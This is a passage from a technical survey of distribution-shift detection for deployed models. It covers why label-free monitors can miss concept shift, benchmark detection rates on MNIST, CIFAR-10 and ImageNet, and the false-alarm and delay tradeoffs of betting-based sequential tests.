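A model that learned the old criteria perfectly is now wrong about every patient with exactly one sign, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. It still predicts "ill" for 50% of patients, with the same confidence as before. The share of patients with each combination of signs has not changed either, so unlabelled records contain no evidence of the shift, however many there are.

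Labelling the records of ten randomly chosen patients would almost certainly reveal the shift. Each record has a 40% chance of exposing an error, so the probability that none of the ten does is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

### Tests on images, loans and shares

Sanderink demonstrated the limit with CIFAR-10 photographs. One model classified the photographs, and a second estimated the classifier's error on each one. Sanderink averaged these estimates over 95 batches of 10,000 images, one for each combination of 19 corruption types and five severity levels. The average had an AUROC of 0.955 for identifying the batches on which the classifier's error had more than doubled.

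Sanderink then kept 10,000 uncorrupted images fixed and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's average error ranged from 0.46 to 16.3, but the AUROC was exactly 0.5. Seven other label-free methods gave the same result, although they had distinguished high-accuracy batches from low-accuracy ones almost perfectly on the corrupted images.

The 0.5 was certain in advance because the images, and therefore the scores, were identical every time. The experiment illustrates the proof but cannot show how often real shifts leave the inputs unchanged. Some of the corruptions suggest that a change in meaning can leave traces in the inputs. Sanderink classed one group of corruptions as altering the correct label, but these also altered the pixels, and the average score tracked the classifier's error on them as closely as on the others.

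Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar check on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults in each of the next ten years. Four monitors tracked its scores, the borrowers' features, and the entropy and confidence of its predictions. Solozobov flipped 3% of the default labels in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards, and none of the monitors' readings changed at all.

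Even without any artificial change, all four monitors exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012, because the borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. An operator could not have told from these alarms whether a quarter of the labels had flipped.

Sanderink also studied a model that ranks up to 100 US shares by expected return. On each of 1,865 trading days, Sanderink used the average estimated error to predict whether the ranking would do badly. The AUROC was about 0.55, close to chance. Concept shift could explain this, but so could the limited effective sample size, since there were few shares and their scores were correlated. These results come from one author's historical simulation, using a list of shares chosen with hindsight.

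### Shifts that the chosen features miss

The same proof applies when the distribution of the inputs X changes but the distribution of s(X), the features or score that the monitor records, does not. Every test based on s(X) then has power equal to its false-alarm probability.

Suppose the hospital's monitor records only the number of signs each patient has. If patients with only a high temperature rise from 20% to 40%, and those with only a fast pulse fall from 20% to zero, the inputs have changed a great deal. But 50% of patients still have no signs, 40% have one and 10% have two. The monitor misses this shift only because of the choice of features, and one that recorded each sign separately would soon detect it.

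Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a shift that conformal test martingales cannot detect. These tests bet on the rank of each new score among earlier ones. In the example, each data point has an input x and a label y, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The score is the probability density of y given x, so it depends only on the distance between y and its predicted value, x/2. Hallberg Szabadváry then moved the mean of x to 20 and the mean of y to 10. The mean of y − x/2 is still 10 − 20/2 = 0, and its spread is unchanged. The scores therefore keep the same distribution, and no strategy for betting on their ranks can win in the long run.

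After a much smaller move, to a mean of 2 for both x and y, the average of y − x/2 became 1. The gambler's wealth grew to more than 10^255 over 10,000 points.

In this work's example, the inputs change a lot but their relation to the labels stays fixed, so the missed shift does not make the model's predictions worse. Solozobov cites the work as a case of the opposite, where the inputs stay the same and the relation changes.

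A missed shift can also make every prediction wrong. In a second paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and monitored its highest class probability. He then replaced each incoming digit with a handwritten letter that had almost the same score. The test could not distinguish the letters from ordinary digits, although the classifier has no correct answer for a letter. It quickly detected letters when he did not match their scores. The experiment shows that such a shift is possible, but a real stream is unlikely to match the scores this closely by accident.

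Most real shifts are probably only partly hidden. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per input, splits into two parts:

D(q‖p) = divergence between the scores + average divergence between inputs with the same score.

A monitor can use only the first part. Suppose a shift has a divergence of 0.02 in the inputs, and the score preserves 1% of it. The monitor then needs about 48,000 inputs instead of 480, by the earlier rule of 9.6 divided by the divergence. If the score preserves none of the divergence, the monitor can't detect the shift with any number of inputs.

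Hallberg Szabadváry shows that the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) makes the hidden part zero, but only for the shift the designer had in mind. The designer can also monitor several scores, testing each separately with a Bonferroni correction. In the example with means of 20 and 10, adding a score based on distance from the old mean reveals the shift. None of these tests is designed for an adversary who shapes the inputs to avoid detection.

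### Shift as a link between data and time

Fabian Hinder and colleagues at Bielefeld University study which shifts a test can detect in principle. They attach the arrival time to each input. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) proves that the distribution changes over time if and only if inputs and their arrival times are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing when an input arrived helps to predict what it looks like.

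Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020) turn this result into a detector in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*. As the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains, the detector uses one window of inputs with their arrival times and doesn't need to split it into old and new data. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is and how close together they arrived. If inputs that arrived close together are also unusually alike, the data depend on time.

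The window must include data from before the shift. If the shift was complete when the window began, the data and the time are independent again. Conformal test martingales have the same weakness when they start without stored data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* reports simulations in which these martingales did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the first input.

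In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues call a detector universal if, given enough data, it gives correct alarms with high probability for every possible stream. Universal detectors exist for changes in the inputs, because good general tests of independence exist. The result does not specify how much data is enough, and a very small shift may require more than any monitor will collect.

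Concept shift means that the label depends on time even when the input is known. In the hospital example, a patient with only a high temperature is ill in the first period and healthy in the second. With two yes-or-no features, a monitor that receives labels can compare patients who have the same signs. With images, the same input almost never occurs twice, so the monitor has to compare labels for similar inputs. If the labels differ, either the relation between input and label has changed or the inputs were not similar enough.

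Hinder and colleagues conclude that no universal detector of concept shift exists, even with labels. Given enough data, a monitor can treat the label as one more feature and detect any change in inputs and labels together, but it cannot always determine whether the relation between them has changed. Assumptions about the data can make this possible. For example, standard tests are available if inputs, labels and time follow a joint normal distribution.

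### Errors as a sign of concept shift

Many monitors that receive labels track the model's error rate and flag a rise as a sign of concept shift. Hinder and colleagues show that either can occur without the other.

A simple type of model uses only the number of signs a patient has. Suppose 40% of patients have exactly one sign, half of them a high temperature and half a fast pulse. At first, those with a high temperature are ill and those with a fast pulse are healthy, and then this reverses. The correct label flips for all of these patients, but the model must give them all the same prediction, so it misclassifies half of them, or 20% of all patients, both before and after the change. Its error rate stays the same, and so does the best model of this type.

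Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*, describe a case where a model's errors rise although the labelling rule stays the same. The correct label is positive if two features have the same sign and negative otherwise. In the first period, the first feature is always negative, so a linear model learns to predict "positive" when the second feature is negative. In the second period, the first feature is always positive, and the model is wrong about every input. The model needs retraining, but the cause of the errors is covariate shift.

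A rise in errors does not always mean that retraining will help. If labels become noisier, for instance because the experts who assign them make more mistakes, the error rate rises even for the best possible model. The 2022 paper proves that a rise in errors reliably indicates a need to retrain if the lowest achievable error rate stays constant, but operators rarely know whether it has.

The 2023 paper tested error-based detectors on streams of six blocks of 250 data points. On electricity-price data, one of these detectors raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of the seven half-blocks that contained no new shift. ShapeDD, a detector that uses only the inputs, raised alarms in an average of 0.2 of the seven and detected the one concept shift in 72% of runs. However, it could detect that shift only because the inputs changed at the same moment as the concept.

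### Ways around the limit

Inputs and their relation to labels often change for the same reason. According to *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), label-free detectors of concept shift assume that the two changes occur together, but nothing guarantees this. The assumption is reasonable when a new clinic starts using a model, because its patients and diagnostic habits may both differ. It is much weaker when a committee revises the diagnostic criteria or a recession makes the usual kind of borrower more likely to default.

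In Sanderink's simulation, the input features were also shifting during 84 trading days in early 2024. Over those days, the average estimated error identified bad days with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.55 over the whole simulation. This fits the idea that a change in inputs can reveal concept shift, but 84 days is a short period.

Even when the inputs and labels change together, an alarm measures only the change in the inputs. Solozobov added the same random noise to borrowers' features in two versions of the loan data and flipped up to 20% of the labels in one of them. The monitors gave identical readings for both. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but its size doesn't reliably show how many predictions are wrong.

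Labels remove the limit because the proof applies only to statistics of the inputs. A fairly small random sample of labelled inputs can be enough. A monitor needs about 770 to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with the usual 90% power and false-alarm probability of 0.001. With enough labels, some monitors can track a deployed model's error rate directly, and the monitors in *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) can separate evidence of concept shift from evidence of label shift.

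The main drawback of monitoring with labels is delay. Solozobov notes that fraud labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive and loan defaults 12 to 36 months. Early outcomes can shorten the wait. Sanderink's model predicts returns over 20 trading days. A CUSUM monitor that checked the model's rankings against the first five days of returns detected 10 of 21 simulated episodes of concept shift, while one that waited for the full 20 days detected five at a similar false-alarm rate. When both detected an episode, the early monitor was typically 25 trading days faster.

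A designer can also assume that some kinds of change won't happen. If only the label frequencies can change, methods such as black-box shift detection can estimate the new frequencies without labels, as *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes.

Unlabelled data can sometimes disprove the label shift assumption. Under the hospital's old criteria, patients with only a high temperature and patients with only a fast pulse were equally common among the ill. If one group doubles and the other disappears, label shift cannot be the whole explanation. But unlabelled data can never confirm the assumption. After the change in diagnostic criteria, the inputs are consistent with unchanged label frequencies, so black-box shift detection would estimate that 50% of patients are ill, when the true figure under the new criteria is 10%.

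## Controlled experiments on batches of inputs

In a deployed system, nobody knows exactly when the inputs changed or by how much, so if a monitor raises no alarm, it may have missed a shift or there may have been none. Researchers avoid this problem by creating the shift themselves. They take a standard dataset, alter a chosen share of it by a chosen amount, and test a sample of the altered data against a sample of the original. They repeat this with different random samples, with and without the alteration. The share of comparisons that raise an alarm estimates the test's power when the data were altered and its false-alarm probability when they were not.

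### Ten simulated shifts

Rabanser and colleagues set the pattern for later experiments. They simulated ten kinds of shift in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10. Three added random noise of increasing strength. Three rotated, moved and enlarged the images, with rotations of up to 10 degrees in the mildest version and 90 in the strongest. One made small adversarial changes, calculated to mislead a classifier, and one removed images of a single class. The last two combined a change to the images with a change in class frequencies.

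Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers drew between 10 and 10,000 of them, set the false-alarm probability at 5%, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. The result for each kind of shift therefore comes from 30 comparisons. The table shows the share of all shifts that several methods detected:

| Features and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
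|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities, separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The softmax probabilities did best overall, and reducing them to the predicted class roughly halved the number of shifts detected at 100 images. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did worst in small samples, because half the data has to be used for training it. The autoencoder in the last row had random weights but did about as well as a trained one, which detected 59% of shifts at 1,000 images.

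Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests detected shifts about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. Neither method was better for all features. With 1,000 images, separate tests detected 70% of shifts and MMD detected 50% when applied to the softmax probabilities, but MMD detected 61% and separate tests 56% when applied to the untrained autoencoder's codes.

### Strength and affected fraction

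The softmax test's 79% detection rate at 10,000 images is an average over shifts that it nearly always detects and shifts that it nearly always misses. At that size, it detected the strongest noise, the medium and strong image changes, and both combinations every time. It detected the mildest noise in only three of 30 comparisons (10%), barely above the 5% expected from false alarms, and that rate was the same at 500 images. The mildest noise has a standard deviation of 1, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, so it would barely change the classifier's outputs.

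The softmax test detected large shifts 54% of the time with 20 images, but it needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts at the same rate. The 50% mark is just a convenient point of comparison. Rabanser and colleagues describe rates above it as better than chance, but a test with a false-alarm probability of 5% beats chance at any detection rate above 5%.

Some of the misses were unavoidable at these sample sizes. The researchers removed images from a class that makes up about 10% of the data, and removing a tenth of that class lowers its share to 9.1%. With 10,000 images in each sample, the expected z-score for this difference is only 2.2, even with a perfect classifier. The Bonferroni correction for ten classes requires 2.8, so the power would be about 27%. The test actually detected class removal 70% of the time at 10,000 images, which is roughly what one would expect if it always detected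 the loss of half the class or more and usually missed the loss of a tenth.

When the shift affected 10% of images instead of all of them, the softmax test needed about a hundred times as many images to detect a similar share of shifts, as the rule for averages predicts. With 10% affected, it detected 11% of shifts at 10 images and 66% at 10,000. With all affected, it detected 64% at 100 images. The close match to the rule is partly luck, because the figures average over ten different shifts.

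Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only 10% of inputs are affected. This is plausible if the affected images are turned on their side, because each one stands out individually, but it would not help if they carry faint noise.

### An unexpected shift in MNIST

An experiment also needs a control in which nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues made theirs by pooling the images and splitting them again at random. They also ran their detectors on MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as samples from the same distribution, and the tests indicated a shift.

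Many of the images that looked most unusual were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The difference is hard to see, and the researchers' check suggested that it did not harm the classifier.

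A monitor that used MNIST's training images as its reference sample would therefore raise an alarm on the official test set. Users can check for this problem by first running the monitor on held-out data that they know the model handles well.

### A partial reproduction

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper about detecting drift in e-commerce data, repeated part of the benchmark with three methods. Its detection rates differed from the original ones by an average of three to five percentage points, depending on the method. The largest gaps, about 14 points, were for tests on random projections (randomly weighted sums of pixels) at 10 and 1,000 images. The paper gives a likely explanation only for the gap at 10 images.

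In the reproduction, all three methods also detected every combined shift in MNIST at 1,000 images, but only about 60% of those in CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that MNIST digits are upright and centred on a plain background, so a rotation or a move is easy to detect, whereas photographs already vary in these ways. The original softmax test detected every combined shift in both collections at that size, so a good choice of features can make up for the difference.

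### The typicality test

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can compute a likelihood for any new input, but it can give high likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs. One such model, Glow, trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. A monitor that flagged only low likelihoods would therefore miss the house numbers.

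*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests an explanation based on how probability behaves in many dimensions. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from N(0, 1). The most probable single image has every number equal to zero, but almost all randomly drawn images lie about √3,072, or 55, away from it. An image close to zero would therefore be suspicious because its likelihood is too high.

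Their typicality test therefore looks for deviations in both directions. It averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch of M inputs and measures how far this average is from the average for the training data. To set the threshold, the researchers drew 50 random batches of the same size from held-out normal images and aimed for a false-alarm probability of 1%. The table shows the share of batches that the test flagged when the generative model was Glow:

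| Training images | New images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test flagged only 1% or 2% of normal batches in these cases. The last row is close to what the averaging formula predicts for a weak score. If the new images moved the log-likelihood by 0.6 standard deviations, the power at these three sizes would be about 4%, 25% and 66%.

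With other combinations of model and data, larger batches did not help. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a second generative model, PixelCNN, on the clothing images. The typicality test then flagged 1% of letter batches at every batch size, compared with 3% to 5% of normal batches. The likelihoods of letters and clothing had almost the same distribution under this model, so averaging over more images did not help tell them apart. An MMD test that used the model's gradients, which measure how the likelihood changes with each pixel, flagged every batch of ten letters.

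Glow trained on photographs of faces failed in a similar way. The average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the held-out faces. Glow easily distinguished letters from clothing, however, so whether a shift leaves the score's distribution unchanged can depend on the model.

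False-alarm rates with PixelCNN reached 5%, well above the intended 1%. The small number of random batches may have contributed, because 50 batches provide little information about an event that should occur in 1% of them.

### Windows of ImageNet photographs

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, used the larger and more varied photographs of ImageNet. They stored 49,000 images as a reference sample and drew windows of 10 to 1,000 images from another 1,000, repeating this on 15 random splits. The shifts included noise, rotation, shrinking, adversarial changes and two collections of naturally difficult photographs.

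Their own detector uses the classifier's confidence. From the reference sample, it calculates ten confidence thresholds that known shares of normal images should exceed, ranging from about 10% to about 90%. For each threshold, it also calculates a lower limit on the share, which should hold with 99% confidence. It then measures the share of images in a new window that exceed each threshold and adds up the shortfalls below the limits.

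The researchers report several measures of accuracy. One of them gives the share of shifted windows that pass as normal when the threshold accepts at least 95% of normal windows. Subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rates below, averaged over all the shifts, for a widely used classifier called ResNet-50:

| Images in the window | Ten confidence thresholds | Softmax probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Average entropy |
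|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 33% | 36% |
| 20 | 70% | 36% | 37% |
| 50 | 83% | 73% | 48% |
| 100 | 80% | 71% | 53% |
| 200 | 90% | 86% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

With windows of ten images, the new detector had the highest AUROC of all the methods, at 0.78, but it detected fewer shifts at this threshold than the two alternatives in the table. AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that would cause far too many false alarms in practice. With windows of 20 to 200 images, the new detector was the best of the three by both measures.

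The figures are rough. At a window size of 1,000, each split provides only one normal window and one shifted window for each shift, and the dip from 83% to 80% between 50 and 100 images is probably noise. The detector's test also treats the ten threshold results for each image as independent, although they all depend on the same confidence value, so an operator who relied on its p-values might get more false alarms than expected. This does not affect the table, because its thresholds come from the scores of normal windows.

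Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that averaging a single-input score over the window is ineffective for detecting shifts. Their results support this for ResNet-50 but less clearly for the two other classifiers they tried. Averaging the highest class probability over windows of 1,000 images gave AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 for those two, while the new detector reached 0.99 for both.

The average top probability failed most clearly on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. For ResNet-50, its AUROC in windows of 1,000 was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the softmax probabilities perfectly separated the same photographs from normal ones in windows of 200.

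In one example window that helps explain the failure, about as many ImageNet-O photographs as normal ones exceeded the lowest confidence threshold, but too few exceeded the higher ones. The shortfall was largest at the threshold that about 40% of normal images exceed. The classifier was apparently neither very unsure nor very sure about most of these photographs, so their average confidence could match that of normal images even though the distribution had a different shape.

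The window size needed for detection varied greatly between shifts. Nearly every method perfectly identified windows of ten photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images that classifiers tend to get wrong. The mildest shrinking of images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the softmax tests needed windows of about 200 images to detect it with an AUROC of 0.91.

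The detector also takes very little computation because it stores only ten thresholds and their limits. With a simulated reference sample of a million images and a window of ten, it took about 0.0005 seconds, while the softmax tests took 97 seconds. Much of this gap probably comes from the softmax tests sorting the whole reference sample for every window. A program that sorted it once and stored the result would only have to look up the ten new values for each class.

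The main version of the detector detects only a loss of confidence, so it would miss a shift that made the classifier more confident than usual. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe a version that checks for changes in both directions, but in their experiments they did not encounter a shift that raised confidence.

### Combining detectors

Choosing a good score in advance is difficult, as the ImageNet-O result suggests, and the choice can make a large difference. Dadalto and colleagues tested 14 detectors by comparing windows of only three images with 1,000 stored ones. When the windows contained cartoons, paintings, origami and other renditions of familiar objects, the AUROC of individual detectors ranged from 0.50 to 0.92. Their method, which combines the p-values of all 14, reached 0.94 with Fisher's method.

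For windows of unfamiliar classes, the best single detector came within 0.002 of the combination. So combining detectors offers little advantage over using the best one, but a large advantage over happening to choose a poor one.

The ranking of detectors can also change with the classifier. In tests on single images using ResNet-50, a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how features vary together, came last among the 14 detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.70. With a large vision transformer, the same score came first at 0.97, ahead of the combination's 0.96.

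A well-chosen subset of detectors could do better than all 14 together. The best combination of four averaged 0.91 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.90 for the full set. But Dadalto and colleagues found those four by trying every subset on the test data, which an operator who doesn't know what the shift will look like cannot do. Dropping the weakest detector isn't a safe alternative, since it did not always improve the result in their experiments.

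Three images were enough because these shifts were so extreme. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76% of ordinary photographs but only 36% of the renditions, even when its choices were limited to the classes that occurred in them.

### Changing from one collection to another

Almansour and Tonguz switched between collections of aerial photographs, which differ in geography and in how the images were taken, instead of corrupting images artificially. The change affected every image. Accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections for the smallest of their three networks, and from 99% to 91% for a vision transformer.

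They ran free monitoring libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs, and most tests detected the change more often in larger windows. The best test succeeded with only 16 photographs, which is consistent with the older results for strong shifts that affect every input. Rabanser and colleagues detected 78% of large shifts with 50 images, even though many of those shifts affected only part of the sample.

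Changing the whole collection makes the result more realistic but harder to interpret. As Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge, several differences occur at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one. For instance, a detector might respond to image sharpness and miss a change of season when the camera stays the same.

The comparison also measured running time, which matters on a drone with a small onboard computer. Scoring a single photograph took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds. The slowest score to compute, the Mahalanobis distance, was also the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the others. The window tests took longer, and the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in one library than in another. MMD usually requires more computation than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, but it was faster here because it ran on a graphics processor.

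These times exclude the wait for a window to fill. At one photograph per second, a window of 64 takes about a minute to fill, so a few milliseconds of computation hardly affect the detection delay. Computation time matters more when the monitor and the model share a processor.

### How the experiments differ from deployment

All these experiments measure power against a known shift and compare methods on the same data, which is rarely possible with records from deployed systems. Their detection rates do not estimate how often monitors catch real shifts, because the researchers chose the mix of shifts. For example, if Rabanser and colleagues had left out the mildest noise, their best method would have detected about 88% of shifts at 10,000 images instead of 79%.

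The simulated shifts are also at full strength from the start, whereas a new scanner or group of users may appear gradually. In the earlier example, a monitor needs about 77 inputs to detect a shift of half a standard deviation if every input is affected. If the affected fraction instead grows by one percentage point with each window of 1,000 inputs, a test on a single window reaches 90% power only after about 28,000 inputs, when about 28% of incoming inputs are affected. An alarm may come sooner, since each earlier window also has some chance of raising one.

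Random sampling makes the inputs independent, so the tests perform better than they would on correlated inputs. With the correlated video frames of the earlier example, matching the detection rate measured on 1,000 shuffled images might require 19,000 frames. Rabanser and colleagues name correlated streams as an open problem for their approach.

Finally, the researcher knows when to look for a shift. Each experiment runs a single test on a batch that is either normal or shifted, so a false-alarm probability of 5% is reasonable. A monitor that keeps testing needs a lower one for each test, which reduces its power to detect shifts. If a test based on an average detects a shift half the time at 5%, it detects the same shift in only 7% of windows at 0.1%. Restoring the 50% detection rate would take about three and a half times as many inputs per window.

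## Controlled experiments on streams of images and text

Experiments on streams resemble deployment more closely than tests on single batches do. Researchers feed a monitor one input at a time, change the distribution partway through, and count how many more inputs arrive before the monitor raises an alarm. They also run streams without any change to count false alarms.

Many recent stream experiments use betting tests, which measure evidence by an imaginary gambler's wealth. The standard version, the conformal test martingale, can miss even a damaging shift if the shift comes early, because shifted data contaminate the reference pool. In simulations from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, only a small fraction of these tests detected an early shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

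### A fixed reference sample and a tax on bets

Shaer and colleagues avoid contamination by ranking every new score against the same stored sample. The rank p̂ is the share of stored scores that are no higher than the new one, so a typical score has a rank near 0.5 and an unusually high one has a rank near 1. If nothing has changed, the ranks should average 0.5, and the gambler bets that they will average above or below that.

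Any error in the stored sample biases every later rank, so a gambler who learns the direction of the bias can keep winning even though nothing has shifted. When Shaer and colleagues ran a test without any correction, it raised too many false alarms, especially with small reference samples.

Their correction charges the gambler for every bet, whether it wins or loses. Liu and colleagues, who build on this method in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, compare the charge to a tax. After each input, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

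1 + κ[η(p̂ − 1/2) − |η|ε].

Here η is the size and direction of the bet, between −1 and 1, and ε is the tax rate. The constant κ = 1/(1/2 + ε) keeps the result from falling below zero.

The tax rate comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's cumulative distribution can stray from the true one. For m stored inputs, the largest gap between the two is at most

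ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 stored inputs and δ = 5%, ε is 0.043. A gambler who bets η = 0.5 then gains 33% when a new score exceeds 90% of the stored ones, compared with 37% if there were no tax to pay. An exactly typical score costs the gambler 4%.

If the reference sample lies within the limit, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but there is no guarantee otherwise. The sample falls outside the limit with probability at most δ, so the overall probability of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 5.1% for α = 0.1% and δ = 5%. A designer who wants an overall guarantee of 0.1% could set both α and δ to 0.05%, but this raises the tax rate for 1,000 stored inputs from 0.043 to 0.064.

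In practice the test raises far fewer false alarms than the guarantee allows. Liu and colleagues ran it on 100 streams without a shift for each of several reference sizes, with α at 5% and δ at 10%. It raised a false alarm in at most 1% of the streams at every size.

### Signals smaller than the tax

The price of this caution is that the test ignores weak signals. The average rank of shifted inputs equals the AUROC, so in the worked example, where the AUROC is 0.55, the shift moves the average rank by 0.05. With δ = 5%, the tax rate is 0.061 for 500 stored inputs. The gambler pays more in tax than the shift brings in, so for a typical reference sample the test cannot accumulate this signal however long it runs. (About one sample in five would, by luck, exaggerate the shift enough to leave a small profit.)

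With 1,000 stored inputs, a margin of 0.007 remains. Even if the gambler knew the best bet from the start, reaching a wealth of 1,000 would take about 23,000 shifted inputs, compared with about 460 if the source distribution were known exactly. The best bet is η = 0.05. Shaer and colleagues set all bets below 0.1 to zero to save wealth when there is no shift, and in this example any bet of 0.1 or more would lose wealth on average. With that setting, their detector would probably miss the shift.

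Liu and colleagues call a shift detectable only if it moves the average rank by more than the tax rate. For detectable shifts, the expected delay is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin by which the move exceeds the tax rate. A larger reference sample therefore helps most when this margin is small. In the worked example, increasing the reference sample from 1,000 inputs to 2,000 cuts the delay from 23,000 shifted inputs to about 3,000.

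Shaer and colleagues used much stronger signals in their experiments. One set used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They used the highest level and scored each image by the entropy of a classifier's predictions. The fixed-reference test beat the standard one when it had at least 500 stored images, but not with 100, where the tax rate is about 0.12. With 100, nine of its 150 runs reached the end of a stream of 37,500 corrupted images without an alarm, compared with four for the standard test. All of these misses involved the "digital" group of corruptions, which changed the scores least.

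### Shifts that come late

The tax also makes a gambler lose money while waiting for a shift, because no bet can win on average before the shift and every bet is still taxed. Suppose a shift will move the scores by one standard deviation, which moves the average rank by 0.26. With 1,000 stored inputs and δ = 10%, the tax rate is 0.039. A gambler who always makes the same bet pays 0.039 per unit bet on each normal input and gains 0.22 after tax on each shifted one. After 4,000 normal inputs, the gambler would need about 700 shifted ones to win back the tax.

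Shaer and colleagues avoid most of this loss by adjusting the bet as results come in and by not placing small bets. When Liu and colleagues simulated late shifts, the gambler typically still had more than a third of the original wealth when the shift began. Most of the delay came afterwards, because the bets grew too slowly. The learning rule divides each adjustment by a running total that grows with every input, so the adjustments after 4,000 normal inputs are about 20 times smaller than after 200.

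Liu and colleagues remove this problem by starting a new gambler at every input, much as e-detectors start new bets. Each gambler ignores all earlier inputs, so data from before the shift doesn't affect the bets of the one who starts just after it.

Each gambler can hold cash, bet on higher ranks or bet on lower ranks, so choosing bets becomes an investment problem with three assets. The gambler follows the universal portfolio, a strategy that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1991. It averages all possible fixed divisions of wealth among the assets, giving more weight to those that would have earned more so far. After k inputs, the gambler has at least 1/(2k + 1) of the wealth that the best fixed division would have produced. The strategy needs no learning rate or minimum bet.

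As in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's method, all the gamblers share a single unit of wealth, so later ones start with less. To reach an alarm threshold of 20 on their own, a gambler who starts after 4,000 normal inputs must multiply their starting share by about 8 million, and one who starts after 8,000 must multiply theirs by about 19 million. Because wealth grows exponentially after a shift, the later gambler takes only about 5% longer to reach the threshold.

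Some increase is unavoidable under this kind of guarantee. Suppose a long period is divided into 1,000 equal windows. A useful monitor should raise an alarm within one window's length of a shift, whichever window the shift begins in. But if no shift occurs, the probabilities of a first alarm in each window can add up to at most α. With α at 5%, at least one window must have a false-alarm probability of no more than 0.005%. A shift that starts there has to produce enough evidence within the window to raise the probability of an alarm from 0.005% to, say, 90%.

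The inequality that Liu and colleagues use in their proof implies that this takes at least 520 inputs in the worked example, and at least 910 with a million windows. The minimum grows logarithmically with the number of possible starting times, so a thousand times as many starting times raises the minimum by only 75%.

The table shows median delays from the simulations, for a shift of one standard deviation and 1,000 stored scores:

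| Normal inputs before the shift | Restarting gamblers | Fixed reference with one gambler | Standard conformal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| 200 | 43 | 44 | 50 |
| 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |

The last two columns also show that contamination matters little when the shift comes late. After 4,000 normal inputs, the standard test's pool contains 5,000 normal scores, and a few hundred shifted ones barely change it. The fixed reference saves only 11 inputs, while restarting saves another 162.

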